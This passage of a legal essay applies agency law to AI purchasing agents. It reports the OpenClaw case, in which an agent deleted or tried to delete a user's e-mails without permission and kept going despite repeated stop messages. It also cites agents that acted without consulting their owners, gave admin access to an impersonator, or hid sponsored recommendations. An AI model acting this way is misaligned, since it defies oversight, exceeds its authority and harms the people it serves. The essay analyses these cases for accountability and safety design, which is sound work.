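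An AI agent has no money and, as the law stands, no capacity to owe anyone damages. Under § 3.05 an agent's liability depends on its own capacity, so the loss stays with the firm or the supplier unless a contract or another rule shifts it to whoever built or ran the software.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had difficulty revoking an AI agent's authority, although this should be easier than revoking a manager's because a user can switch the software off.

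She was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that ran on a small desktop computer and took messages from her phone. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. On his blog, Willison (2026) reproduces her post about what followed and describes her screenshot. The agent started running commands to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, so she ran to the computer to end it by hand.

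Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the AI agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete e-mails.

According to Goldman, the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction to wait. The screenshot can't confirm her explanation. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, concludes that the interface did not treat her limit as durable.

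In legal terms, the AI agent never had authority to delete anything, since Yue had asked only for suggestions. Her 6:01 message repeated a limit that already applied, and her 6:02 message revoked whatever authority was left. A human assistant would have had notice as soon as they read those messages.

OpenClaw's later documentation describes one way such messages can come too late. A message sent during a run normally waits for the model's next decision, which comes after any tool already running has finished. If the message can't join the run, it waits until the run ends. Users can choose an "interrupt" setting that aborts the run, but it isn't the default. The February version may have worked differently, so the documentation doesn't establish what happened to Yue's messages.

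Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw, numbered for the day after the story broke, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run (OpenClaw, 2026). Both match messages that Yue had sent, although the release notes don't mention her. The program recognises a phrase only when it stands alone. In law, a revocation can take any form that the agent ought to understand. Any assistant would understand "for heaven's sake leave my e-mail alone", but a list of fixed phrases may well miss it.

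The case also came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who used "accountability laundering" to describe companies that respond to harm by blaming the algorithm. That defense is also weak in agency law, because an algorithm can't owe anything and so can't take over anyone else's liability.

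### Work already in flight

Stopping the AI agent may not be enough, because it may already have made a reservation that turns into an order at midnight, or passed part of the job to another program. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol for this problem, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, the recorded permission on which everything else rests. The protocol is meant to establish that this grant can no longer cause anything new.

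Suppose the AI agent reserves 25 laptops in the afternoon, the reservation is due to become an order at midnight, and the owner revokes the agent's grant at 18:00. The protocol starts with a cut, a permanent entry in a central record that retires the grant, so nobody can use it to issue further permissions. The cut doesn't affect the reservation, which the supplier already holds. The supplier's system therefore has to install a fence, a check at the point where a reservation becomes an order. If the fence is in place by 18:20, it rejects the midnight order because that order depends on the retired grant.

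An order that the supplier's system accepted at 18:10, after the cut and before the fence, still stands. The system issues a receipt recording that it accepted the order before the fence, and under what authority.

Messages between systems must be tracked separately. Each one carries a unique label and must end in exactly one recorded outcome: acceptance, rejection at a fence, or expiry. Otherwise the purchasing program's outbox and the supplier's inbox could both be empty while an order was still in transit.

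The protocol also covers work with more than one source of authority. If the firm's Manchester manager had separately authorised the same reservation, it could go ahead, but only after the system had explicitly switched it to the Manchester grant. If the purchase had needed approval from both the owner and the finance director, losing either approval would stop it.

A checker then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every fence is in place and the records account for every item. "Not quiescent" means the checker found something still live. "Indeterminate" means it lacks evidence. If a supplier never answers, the verdict stays indeterminate, however long the owner waits.

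Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases locally, without contacting any real service. In the central comparison, a worker program schedules an action, receives and acknowledges a cancellation, then attempts the action anyway. The action succeeded in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in the one run with a cut but no fence. It failed in both runs that had a cut and a fence, and in two further fenced runs, one with a restart and one with a process holding out-of-date records. All 17 cases matched the outcomes Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records they deliberately altered. They designed the cases to separate these mechanisms, so the results are good evidence that the fence is what stops a late action. The results don't show whether real suppliers would install one.

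A fence serves much the same purpose as notifying the supplier under § 3.11. An owner who cuts off an agent's authority without adding a fence is like one who dismisses a purchasing manager without warning the firms that take the manager's orders. In Yue's case, the fence would have belonged at the mail service, which could then have refused the deletions regardless of what the AI agent had read.

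### When the principal changes part of the instruction

A principal often wants to change part of an instruction rather than withdraw all of it. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle such a change when the user states it outright.

One study used 181 web tasks, such as finding a flight, built from two existing collections. Each task begins with an instruction, and revisions follow when the AI agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results. A revision may add a requirement, replace one, or replace one only if a condition holds. An example of the last kind is a user who will accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The tasks average about seven requirements. Five models attempted them, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

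The share of tasks in which the AI agent met every requirement ranged from 28.2% for GPT-6.1-Sol to 43.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All five models scored between 66.8% and 69.4% on a separate measure of whether the next few actions after a revision fitted the new wish. Reacting properly at first didn't guarantee a good result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met an average of 68.3% of a revision's requirements when it reacted properly to that revision, and 64.4% when it didn't.

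The low success rates reflect both trouble with revisions and the difficulty of the tasks themselves. If the AI agent never gets far enough to receive a revision, the requirements in it count as failures. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues took 30 of the tasks that only add requirements and compared giving all the requirements at the start with giving them in stages. Scores were higher with staged delivery in 32% of the comparisons, lower in 28% and unchanged in 40%. The scoring also deserves some caution because it relied on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the five models under test.

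How the harness passes on a revision made a clearer difference. In a comparison using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on some of the tasks, the researchers merged the old and new instructions into one and let the AI agent continue from where it was. The average score rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and average steps fell from 50.3 to 44.9. Resetting the browser and clearing the history lowered the score to 0.586. For the laptops, this suggests that an owner who moves the office to Bradford should have the harness replace the message of 2 March with an updated one and keep the quotations the AI agent has already collected.

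### Lapse has no sender

Somebody has to trigger each of these mechanisms. A user has to type OpenClaw's stop phrase, somebody has to order the cut, and DynaRev delivers its revisions to the AI agent's context window. The conditional revisions come closest to lapse because the AI agent has to check a fact itself, but the user has still told it which fact to check.

On 12 March the owner is travelling and doesn't know about the lease. The landlord knows about the lease but not about the instruction to buy laptops. Only the AI agent has access to both, so any stop message would have to come from it.

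If the agent makes the connection, it can use the same mechanisms on itself. It can cancel its reservation, withdraw any permissions it has passed on and tell the owner. If it doesn't, the reservation becomes an order at midnight, and the supplier has no reason to refuse it.

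## Adapting an instruction that no longer fits

Suppose the landlord's e-mail of 12 March, instead of cancelling the lease, says that a neighbouring tenant is keeping part of the floor, so the firm will have room for 25 desks instead of the planned 40. The Leeds office is still opening and its staff still need laptops, so the AI agent's authority has almost certainly not ended. But the number in the owner's message no longer matches the office, and the agent has to work out what the message now means.

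### Reading an instruction for its purpose

Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has authority to take acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, based on how the agent reasonably understands those objectives and the principal's words "when the agent determines how to act". A manager deciding on 12 March how many laptops to order must therefore take the landlord's e-mail into account. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its reporter, connects this timing with the agent's duty to follow the principal's present wishes.

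Under § 2.02(3), the agent's view of the objectives has to fit what the principal conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from "the circumstances creating the agency". Because those circumstances are in the past, the most natural reading is that the agent infers the purpose mainly from how the task began and uses current facts to decide how to serve it. A manager can't conclude on 12 March that the owner was trying to modernise all the firm's computers if nothing on 2 March suggested it.

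The agent's loyalty to the principal also affects which readings of an instruction are reasonable. If a supplier has promised the manager a gift for every order above 20 machines, the manager can't insist on the literal "40" to get the gift.

An AI agent often acts some time after it decides. It might settle on a supplier on 10 March and schedule the order for the 13th. Its reading of the instruction may have been reasonable on the 10th, but § 2.01 requires a reasonable belief when the order goes out, so the agent needs to check again before then.

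Even a generous reading of an instruction's purpose has limits, as the Nebraska nursing-home case showed. Similarly, in an Open Casebook exercise, an agent hired to buy rare gaming books has no authority to accept a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated claims against the seller to arbitration, even if signing would secure the books. An AI agent could face the same problem if a supplier's checkout page bundled the laptops with a three-year support subscription. Buying the bundle would serve the Leeds office, but it would also commit the firm to a subscription the owner never mentioned.

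### The horses and the general

An instruction is harder to adapt when the agent doesn't know the reason for it. Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells the agent who buys its animals to buy no more horses, and then one of the horses dies. Whether the agent may replace it depends on why the owner gave the instruction.

If the owner imposed the ban because the stables were full, the horse's death has freed a stall and the owner may well want another horse. If the owner was worried about the cost of hay, a replacement would bring back the expense that the death removed. The agent can't tell from the empty stall which reason the owner had. If it doesn't know the reason, it should ask, and follow the ban as worded until somebody answers.

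A patrol might come across an unguarded enemy general. Capturing him seems to be what the patrol's commanders would want, but then it emerges that the two sides are holding secret peace talks, which the capture could wreck.

Unlike the menagerie's buyer, the patrol doesn't know that it is missing information, because every fact it can see supports the capture. Better observation wouldn't help, since the people who sent the patrol are deliberately keeping the talks secret from it. Under § 2.02 the capture might still count as reasonable, and a principal who keeps secrets has to bear some of the risk of doing so. But any sensible agent knows that principals keep secrets, and should be less confident in its inferences for that reason.

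Suppose the AI agent learns that the Leeds lease is gone and notices e-mails in which Manchester staff complain about slow computers. Sending the first 15 laptops to Manchester would look helpful and fit everything in the mailbox. But the owner may be travelling to negotiate the closure of the Manchester office, and would have good reason to keep that out of a mailbox the staff can read.

This argument can go too far, because some hidden fact is always possible, and an agent that gave that possibility much weight would never adapt anything. It would also have no reason to trust the original instruction, which a secret plan could undermine just as easily. The argument is strongest when an agent is about to do something that the principal never mentioned and couldn't easily undo. Sending the laptops to Manchester is a fairly mild case, because a van can bring them back.

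### Twenty-five desks

The AI agent ordered 15 laptops on 6 March. If the office will hold 25 people, it needs ten more, at a cost of up to £9,000. Under the original instruction, the agent would buy 25 more for up to £22,500.

The number of laptops the firm needs depends on how many staff it has, so 25 desks doesn't necessarily mean 25 laptops. The firm may already have hired 40 people who will take turns at the desks and work from home on other days. In that case the smaller office doesn't change the number of laptops needed, and may make it more important that they are portable. The agent might find the answer in the mailbox, for instance if it contains 40 signed job offers.

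If it doesn't, the agent can still order ten laptops with some confidence, because the firm needs at least 25 on either view. Only the last 15 are in doubt, so the agent should ask before ordering them. The change has narrowed what the agent may do immediately but hasn't ended its authority, and § 3.09(2) allows for that if it applies to each action separately.

A supplier who sells the firm only ten laptops also needs to know that the sale binds the firm. California Civil Code § 2331, reproduced in Justia's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010), binds a principal to an incomplete performance that fits the "whole purpose and scope" of the authority. Ten laptops are useful without the other 15. The rule would apply differently to a developer who sent an agent to buy two adjoining plots for one large building, because a single plot might be too small to use.

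### A laptop at £915

Now suppose the office keeps its 40 desks, but on 12 March the supplier discontinues the laptop model the AI agent has been buying. The owner never specified a model. If another suitable laptop costs £890, the agent can buy that one, because the purpose and limits of the instruction haven't changed.

The supplier, however, recommends the old model's successor, which costs £915. It would match the first 15 machines, so the firm's technician would have only one kind to maintain. The agent could argue that the purchase fits the budget. The first 15 cost £12,900 and 25 of the new model would cost £22,875, for a total of £35,775. That is £225 less than 40 laptops at £900 each.

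But the owner said "up to £900 each" and didn't mention a total. Perhaps £900 was a rough guess and the owner would think £15 too small to ask about. It might equally be the point above which the firm's insurer wants each item listed, or the most the owner has agreed with a business partner to spend per person. The AI agent is in the patrol's position. Its arithmetic is correct, but it may not know the reason for the limit.

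Section 2.02 gives the agent little help. The agent's understanding of the objective has to accord with what the owner conveyed, and the owner conveyed the price limit in the same sentence as the laptops. The objective was therefore to equip Leeds at that price. The extra £15 could be called "necessary" to equip Leeds if no suitable laptop cost less than £900, but an agent that drops the limit for that reason has changed the objective.

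Buying fewer laptops than instructed and paying more than instructed both depart from the owner's words, but paying more needs a much stronger justification. The owner has already agreed to buy each of the first 25 laptops, so an agent that stops there has done nothing without consent, whereas the owner has never agreed to buy any laptop at £915. Mistakes also tend to be easier to repair when an agent has done too little. The owner can order 15 more next week, while a supplier may refuse to take back 25 that it has delivered. But an agent told to renew the firm's fire insurance does great harm by waiting a day too long.

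The principal's control matters as well. In DeMott's account, an agent extends the principal's reach. Some other fiduciaries stand in for the person they serve and use their own judgement about that person's best interests. An agent free to relax a limit whenever that seemed to serve the instruction's purpose would move towards that second role. The principal would then have no simple way to set a firm limit, because the agent could read "up to £900" as "about £900, or more if you think it's worth it".

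DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that an agent who breaches the § 8.09 duty to stay within actual authority must compensate the principal for the loss. For the laptops, that loss would be at most the £375 spent over the limit, if the firm could have bought equally good machines at £900.

An agent who oversteps with good intentions is still in breach, but the intentions affect how seriously a court regards it. In *Price v. Keyes*, an 1875 New York case (reproduced by Counsel Stack), there was evidence that agents had sold a property as a whole against the owner's spoken instructions. The court said that such a sale would breach their duty and make them liable, but would not in itself be fraud, and that agents frequently overstep their limits. A manager who bought at £915 to help the firm would be in a better position than one who did it for a bribe, but would still have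 exceeded their authority.

### Emergencies

Some states allow an agent to disobey instructions in an emergency. Section 2320 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* permits this when it is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) contains almost the same sentence, which the state first enacted in 1895.

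These are state statutes, but they are probably a fair guide to American law more widely. DeMott counts seven states, including California and Montana, that have codified many of their general agency rules, and finds that courts there often reach the same results as they would under judge-made law.

Suppose the owner has told a purchasing manager to leave all delivered laptops in the Leeds storeroom until the office opens. On the night of 14 March, a pipe bursts in the room above, and water starts coming through the ceiling. The manager can't reach the owner, so he or she hires a van and moves the 15 laptops to Manchester. The firm paid £12,900 for the laptops, and the van costs £200. An owner would be very unlikely to object, and by morning it would be too late to ask.

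The power extends only to "dealing with the subject of the agency". The manager may rescue the laptops from the flood but may not take out new insurance for the firm's other offices, even if that seems sensible at the time. The word "clearly" also excludes doubtful cases. The £915 laptop fails this test because its benefit to the firm is debatable, and with eleven days left there is time to write to the owner.

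The time condition is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a Montana rancher's agent in 1895. The rancher's agent might have needed two days to get a letter out, whereas an AI agent can send an e-mail in a second, but the owner may not read it for a week. If sending a message counted as communicating, the emergency power would almost never apply to software. A better test is whether the owner could answer in time to prevent the harm. Under that test, the AI agent should send the message and book the van at the same time, since sending takes almost no effort and the owner might be awake.

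### The duty to tell the principal

An agent that adapts an instruction has to report what it has learned. Under § 8.11, as DeMott explains it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal the facts it knows that are material to the agent's duties. The landlord's e-mail about the smaller floor is clearly material, and so is the discontinuation of the old laptop model if the agent wants to spend more on the new one.

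The duty to inform also covers the agent's own conduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (Delaware, 2016), the company's board had given its chief executive directions about hiring a second-in-command. The court held that she might have breached her duty both by failing to follow them and by keeping changes to the new executive's pay from the board. An AI agent that bought ten laptops when the owner asked for 25 more should likewise tell the owner that the order is 15 short, along with the news about the desks.

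The agent doesn't have to pass on a fact if that would violate a superior duty to someone else. A lawyer who learned of the landlord's plans in confidence from another client could not tell the firm. The principal can also ask not to hear about certain things. An owner who writes "no e-mails about deliveries while I'm away" has limited the duty, but the agent still has to interpret that message like any other, and it wouldn't reasonably cover the loss of a lease.

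Reporting matters partly because the law often treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows. The landlord's e-mail might give the firm ten days to object to the smaller floor, and the AI agent might read it on 12 March without telling the owner. If the agent were a human manager, the firm could lose its right to object before the owner learned of the e-mail.

For the same reason, an agent shouldn't stop work without telling the principal. DeMott treats doing so as a breach of the duty of loyalty, at least if the silence is voluntary. She cites *Maples v. Thomas*, a 2012 US Supreme Court case in which lawyers abandoned a man on death row and nobody filed his appeal on time. The Court held that they had ceased to represent him, so he didn't have to bear the consequences of their failure. Few principals have that protection, or would want to depend on it. If an AI agent rightly concludes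 that its authority to buy has lapsed, but ends its run without a message, the owner is left believing that 40 laptops are on the way.

Section 8.11 requires the agent to tell the owner about the desks, but the owner doesn't have to explain the £900 limit. The agent may have to accept an answer that makes no sense to it, even after telling the owner everything it knows.

### The German rule

Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the German Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, applies to a mandate, in which one person handles a matter for another. The agent may depart from the principal's instructions if the agent may assume, in the circumstances, that the principal would approve if they knew the facts. But the agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

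A mandate in the strict sense is unpaid, but § 675 extends § 665 to paid contracts for managing another person's affairs, so the rule also covers professional agents. The German text is authoritative. According to Gesetze im Internet, the online collection of German federal law, the translation includes amendments up to August 2021, and the German version may be more recent.

Section 665 specifies that the imagined principal knows the facts, which § 3.09(2) leaves open. It also separates the agent's guess about what the principal would want from permission to act on that guess. Even a correct guess is normally not enough, because the principal is entitled to make the decision.

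Under this rule, the agent clearly has to write to the owner about the £915 laptop on 12 March and wait for a reply. The owner would quite likely approve, but a few days' delay endangers nothing. The answer is less clear on 20 March if the owner still hasn't replied and delivery takes three days. Section 665 doesn't define danger or say how long the agent must wait. The burst pipe is clearly a danger. Leaving new staff without computers is inconvenient and costs money, but whether it counts as a danger is debatable.

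In the 25-desk case, the agent following this rule would notify the owner before giving up on the last 15 laptops. It wouldn't buy them while it waited, so to an observer it would seem to have dropped them. But if the owner replied on 18 March that all 40 staff were coming, the agent would still have five days to finish the job.

Swiss law is stricter. Under article 397 of the Code of Obligations (*Obligationenrecht*, unofficial copy on droit-bilingue.ch), an agent may depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent it from getting permission and it may safely assume that the principal would have agreed. If an agent departs without meeting both conditions and the principal is harmed, the agent has performed the mandate only if it accepts liability for the damage. A human manager in Zurich who was sure about the £915 model could therefore depart from the instruction and offer to cover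 the £375. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so it could do the same only if a person or company agreed to cover the damage.

Austria applies the German test to commission agents, who trade in their own name on someone else's account. Under JUSLINE's *§ 385 UGB Weisungen des Kommittenten*, a principal whose agent departs from instructions without justification can claim damages and also refuse to accept the deal, which would leave the agent with 25 laptops.

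German law also limits the liability of agents who go beyond their instructions to protect someone. Under § 680 of the Civil Code, in an older translation (LawEuro's *Agency without specific authorisation*), a person who acts without authority to ward off a danger threatening someone else is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing and gross negligence. If the manager who rescued the laptops had no mandate covering them and accidentally dropped one on the stairs, the manager would probably not be liable, but would still have to tell the owner as soon as feasible.

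Another German provision, § 674, covers an agent who carries on because it hasn't heard that the job is over. If a mandate ends in some way other than revocation, the law treats it as continuing for the agent's benefit until the agent learns of the end or ought to know of it. For example, if an event ends the manager's mandate on 9 March and the news first reaches the mailbox on the 11th, an order placed on the 10th would still fall within the mandate as far as the manager is concerned, and the manager could claim necessary expenses under § 670. This rule deals directly with the difficulty that § 3.09(2), read literally, creates for the days between an event and the news of it.

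Under section 672, if the mandate ends because the principal has died or lost legal capacity, and delay would be dangerous, the agent must continue the work until an heir or legal representative can take over. The California and Montana emergency rules, by contrast, only give an agent a power to act.

Section 674 protects the agent, so it doesn't determine what the supplier can claim. The Civil Code covers authority towards outsiders separately, in §§ 164 to 181. An employee who orders 25 laptops a day too late has wages and savings at stake, and § 674 protects the employee against the firm's claims. An AI agent that places the same order has no wages or savings to protect.

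## Whether the rule can guide software that is not a legal agent

American law doesn't treat an AI agent as a legal agent, although the laptop example puts one in a purchasing manager's place. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's comment on § 1.04: "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Only a person can fill either role, and § 1.04 limits "person" to individuals, government bodies and organisations that can hold rights and incur obligations.

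The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In 2006, DeMott compared them to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine. Kolt thinks such descriptions are out of date, and points out that the comment contains the words "at present" and cites only one article. Some scholars would treat a computer like a human agent when a business uses it like one. But Kolt accepts the apparent consensus that an AI agent can't be a legal agent today.

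### Liability and conduct

Lawyers can use agency law to decide who pays for what an AI agent did, and developers can use it as a standard for how an AI agent should behave. The Restatement's comment matters a great deal for deciding who pays but very little for deciding how the agent should behave.

If the AI agent is an instrument, its order of 12 March for 25 laptops is probably the firm's own order, much as if the owner had set up a standing payment and forgotten about it. The software has no authority as an agent that § 3.09(2) could end, and the supplier doesn't need to rely on apparent authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a case with a similar result, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

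Using lapse to decide liability for software could produce bad results. The firm might refuse to pay for the 25 laptops on the ground that its software should have interpreted the landlord's e-mail correctly. Careless software would then give the firm a better defence than careful software. Apparent authority would often defeat that argument, but where it didn't, the supplier would have no manager to sue. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, objects more broadly that agency law stops being useful when an AI system acts beyond its user's control, because a principal isn't liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority.

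A developer can still train a model to follow § 3.09(2) even if the model is not a legal agent. Kolt likewise uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for the problems of AI agents and leaves aside whether it legally applies to them.

### The case for borrowing the rule

Kolt's main example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which website to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of marketing are acceptable. A longer instruction would help, but nobody can foresee every situation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that an AI system pursuing an incomplete goal often takes to an extreme whatever the user forgot to mention. An AI agent given only a profit target might reach it by misleading customers.

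Agency law already has a method for reading incomplete instructions. Under § 2.02, the agent works out what the principal wants at the moment of acting, and sometimes has to ask. The duty of loyalty bars the agent from exploiting gaps in the instructions, so the principal doesn't have to forbid every trick individually. Kolt suggests combining this approach with AI agents that remain uncertain about their users' goals, since an uncertain agent is more likely to ask.

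Desai and Riedl are more cautious. They reject applying agency law directly to AI agents and treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can meet by other means. One is the API, the fixed interface through which one program makes requests of another. An ordering API could reject any laptop above £900, whether or not the AI agent understood why, but it would have no field for whether the firm still has an office in Leeds.

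That part has to come from the model's judgement, and so from value alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argue that alignment should include them. Lapse would fit there too, because it also concerns what the principal would want from an agent that nobody is watching.

### The case against

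Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the comparison with human agents fails in several ways. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, makes many of the same arguments, some in identical words, so it adds detail but little independent support.

Their first objection concerns consent. An AI agent can't enter an agreement, own property or lose a licence, and programming it to behave dutifully doesn't place it under a duty.

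The second objection is that an AI agent lacks the motives that the law relies on. Suppose a homeowner tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained. A human agent has selfish reasons to refuse, because the buyers could sue and the state could take away the agent's licence. A model without safety training would write the description. Any caution an AI agent shows has to come from training or instructions, so the duty becomes a design specification that somebody must write in advance.

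Control over an AI agent is also divided. A supplier can try to persuade a purchasing manager but can't directly change how the manager thinks. With an AI agent, one company trains the model, another may host it, a third may build the harness, and the user adds an instruction. Each affects what the agent does, and the user can't see most of this influence. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. An AI agent choosing between laptop suppliers could do the same.

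Supporters have a good answer to the objection about consent. Consent determines whether a legal relationship exists, and a developer can borrow a method for reading instructions without one. The objection about motives is weaker against Desai and Riedl, who never proposed to steer software with penalties. They want a specification, which is what Cheong and colleagues say the duty becomes.

The critics' strongest reply is that somebody has to write the specification beforehand. Section 3.09(2) is useful because the owner didn't have to foresee the landlord's e-mail. If a developer had to list every change that could undermine every task, borrowing the rule would achieve nothing. Language models weaken this reply because a developer can give them a general instruction instead of a list. But a model that understands a rule may still fail to follow it. Shapira and colleagues, whose work Cheong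 and colleagues describe, recorded an AI agent that recognised it should consult its owner before granting another person's request about some files, then granted it without asking. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but if such failures were common, § 3.09(2) would be useless in practice.

*Agents Aren't Agents* adds that legal language may mislead customers. A user who believes an AI agent owes them loyalty may supervise it less, while the provider's terms of service limit what the user can recover. This is a good reason for providers to be careful about what they promise, but not a reason to avoid training the AI agent to stop when the lease falls through.

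### What a reasonable AI agent would conclude

Two parts of § 3.09(2) apply to software without much trouble. The first is evidence of a change, and the landlord's e-mail is equally good evidence whether a manager or a program opens it. The second is what the principal would now agree to, which depends on the owner and not on who applies the rule.

The words "should reasonably conclude" are harder to apply, because they require comparing the agent with a reasonable one. Under § 8.08, an agent must normally show the care, competence and diligence usual among agents in similar circumstances. Cheong and colleagues explain that licensing exams, court decisions, professional codes and insurers have together established what a careful broker or lawyer does. AI agents have no comparable institutions. Benchmark scores rank models but don't establish how well an AI agent must perform before a firm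 can sensibly let it spend £22,500.

Comparing an AI agent with other AI agents would set a poor standard, because if most products overlooked the landlord's e-mail, overlooking it would become normal and therefore count as reasonable. An ordinary purchasing manager is a better starting point for the comparison, although an AI agent may have more legal knowledge than any manager and less information about the office.

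Suppose the landlord writes that the lease is over because he has sold the building. A manager would probably believe him. An AI agent might know that, in English law, selling a building doesn't normally end a tenant's lease, and conclude that the Leeds office is safe. But a manager who had lunch with the business's owner in February might remember that the owner hoped for a way out of Leeds. The AI agent would buy 25 laptops that the business no longer wants, even though it was right about the law.

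A workable substitute would ask what a careful purchasing manager would conclude from the records the AI agent read or should have opened, and from any other information available to the model. A careful manager working only from a mailbox would also realise that much office conversation never reaches it. The AI agent should therefore report its legal point to the owner, who can decide whether to fight for the lease.

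Kolt notes that there is no settled way to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". The harness's log can record whether the landlord's e-mail was in the context window when the order went out, which is more direct evidence than a court can get of what was in a manager's memory. But the log doesn't show whether the model connected the e-mail with the order, and asking the model may not help. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what produced its answer.

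Developers can also test an AI agent's judgement repeatedly, whereas a court considers one decision by one manager. A developer can present the situation of 12 March to the agent 1,000 times and count how often it places the order. Since models can respond differently to the same text, the agent might stop 970 times and order 30 times. Agency law doesn't set a reasonable error rate, so the developer or the firm would have to choose one, and it should presumably be lower for £22,500 of laptops than for a £20 cable.

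### Liability without a liable agent

Personal liability is the part of agency law that fails most clearly for software. A manager who may have to pay for unwanted laptops has a reason to read the landlord's letter carefully, but robots "don't necessarily care about money", as the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write in a passage Kolt quotes. A developer could build an AI agent that tried to protect its own funds, but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

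Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem. Human agents frequently cause harm because they are disloyal, while an AI agent may be unable to do the job. For example, the threat of a fine wouldn't help an AI agent that can't understand a lease.

The law can put pressure on companies instead, but an injured customer may struggle to prove whether the trainer, the host or the developer caused a bad order. Cheong and colleagues propose shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the evidence, and imposing strict liability for certain kinds of harm. Shifting the burden would suit cases like the laptops, because the company running the AI agent is likely to hold the logs. The shift would also have to stop companies from discarding logs, which *Agents Aren't Agents* considers a likely response to liability.

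Liability also discourages a human agent from both placing orders without authority and abandoning a valid instruction. An AI agent's developer determines how it balances those two risks. If customers complain more about unfinished tasks than about unwanted purchases, the developer has a commercial reason to make the AI agent keep going.

### Whose assent counts

So far the owner has been the only person giving instructions. Suppose instead that the Leeds office manager uses the AI agent every day, the firm pays for it and a software company provides it. On 12 March, after hearing about the lease, the office manager writes, "Keep ordering, we'll find another building."

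The firm is the principal, and the office manager can speak for it only within the authority it has given her. If the owner put her in charge of equipping the office, her message may count as new assent by the firm. If she is only allowed to check deliveries, her message is useful information about the firm's plans but doesn't authorise another order.

The AI agent also needs to know that she wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues found that one AI agent gave administrator access to someone who contacted it in a new channel under a copied display name. An agent should check a message that releases £22,500 more carefully than one that asks it to wait, because obeying a false request to wait would usually do less harm.

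The software company's position is different because it isn't buying any laptops. It can bar its product from making certain purchases, and the AI agent should comply even if the firm objects. *Agents Aren’t Agents* warns that software loyal only to its user would become an "AI henchman", carrying out illegal or harmful commands. But the company can't assent to purchases for the firm. If it had a sponsorship deal with the laptop maker and wanted the orders to continue, the agent should disregard that preference.

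Agency law allows coprincipals to appoint one agent for the same transaction (§ 3.16), but the software company hasn't joined the firm in buying computers. Its restrictions are better understood as conditions on using the product, much as a van-hire company can forbid customers to take a van abroad without having any say in what they deliver.

Sometimes the company that provides the software may be the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to offer new authors' books to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its software did. If the Leeds firm had hired a purchasing service of this kind, § 3.09(2) could apply to the service company as law, though the company might well try to limit its duties in the contract.

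### Amazon and Perplexity

A current lawsuit tests whether an AI agent inherits its user's permission to enter a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop through a user's Amazon account. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon, which had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

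On 9 March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon hadn't given it, regardless of what users had allowed. The court relied on an earlier case in which a company needed permission from both Facebook and Facebook's users after Facebook had told it to stay out. On that approach, a customer can't give an AI company permission that the website has withdrawn.

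Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

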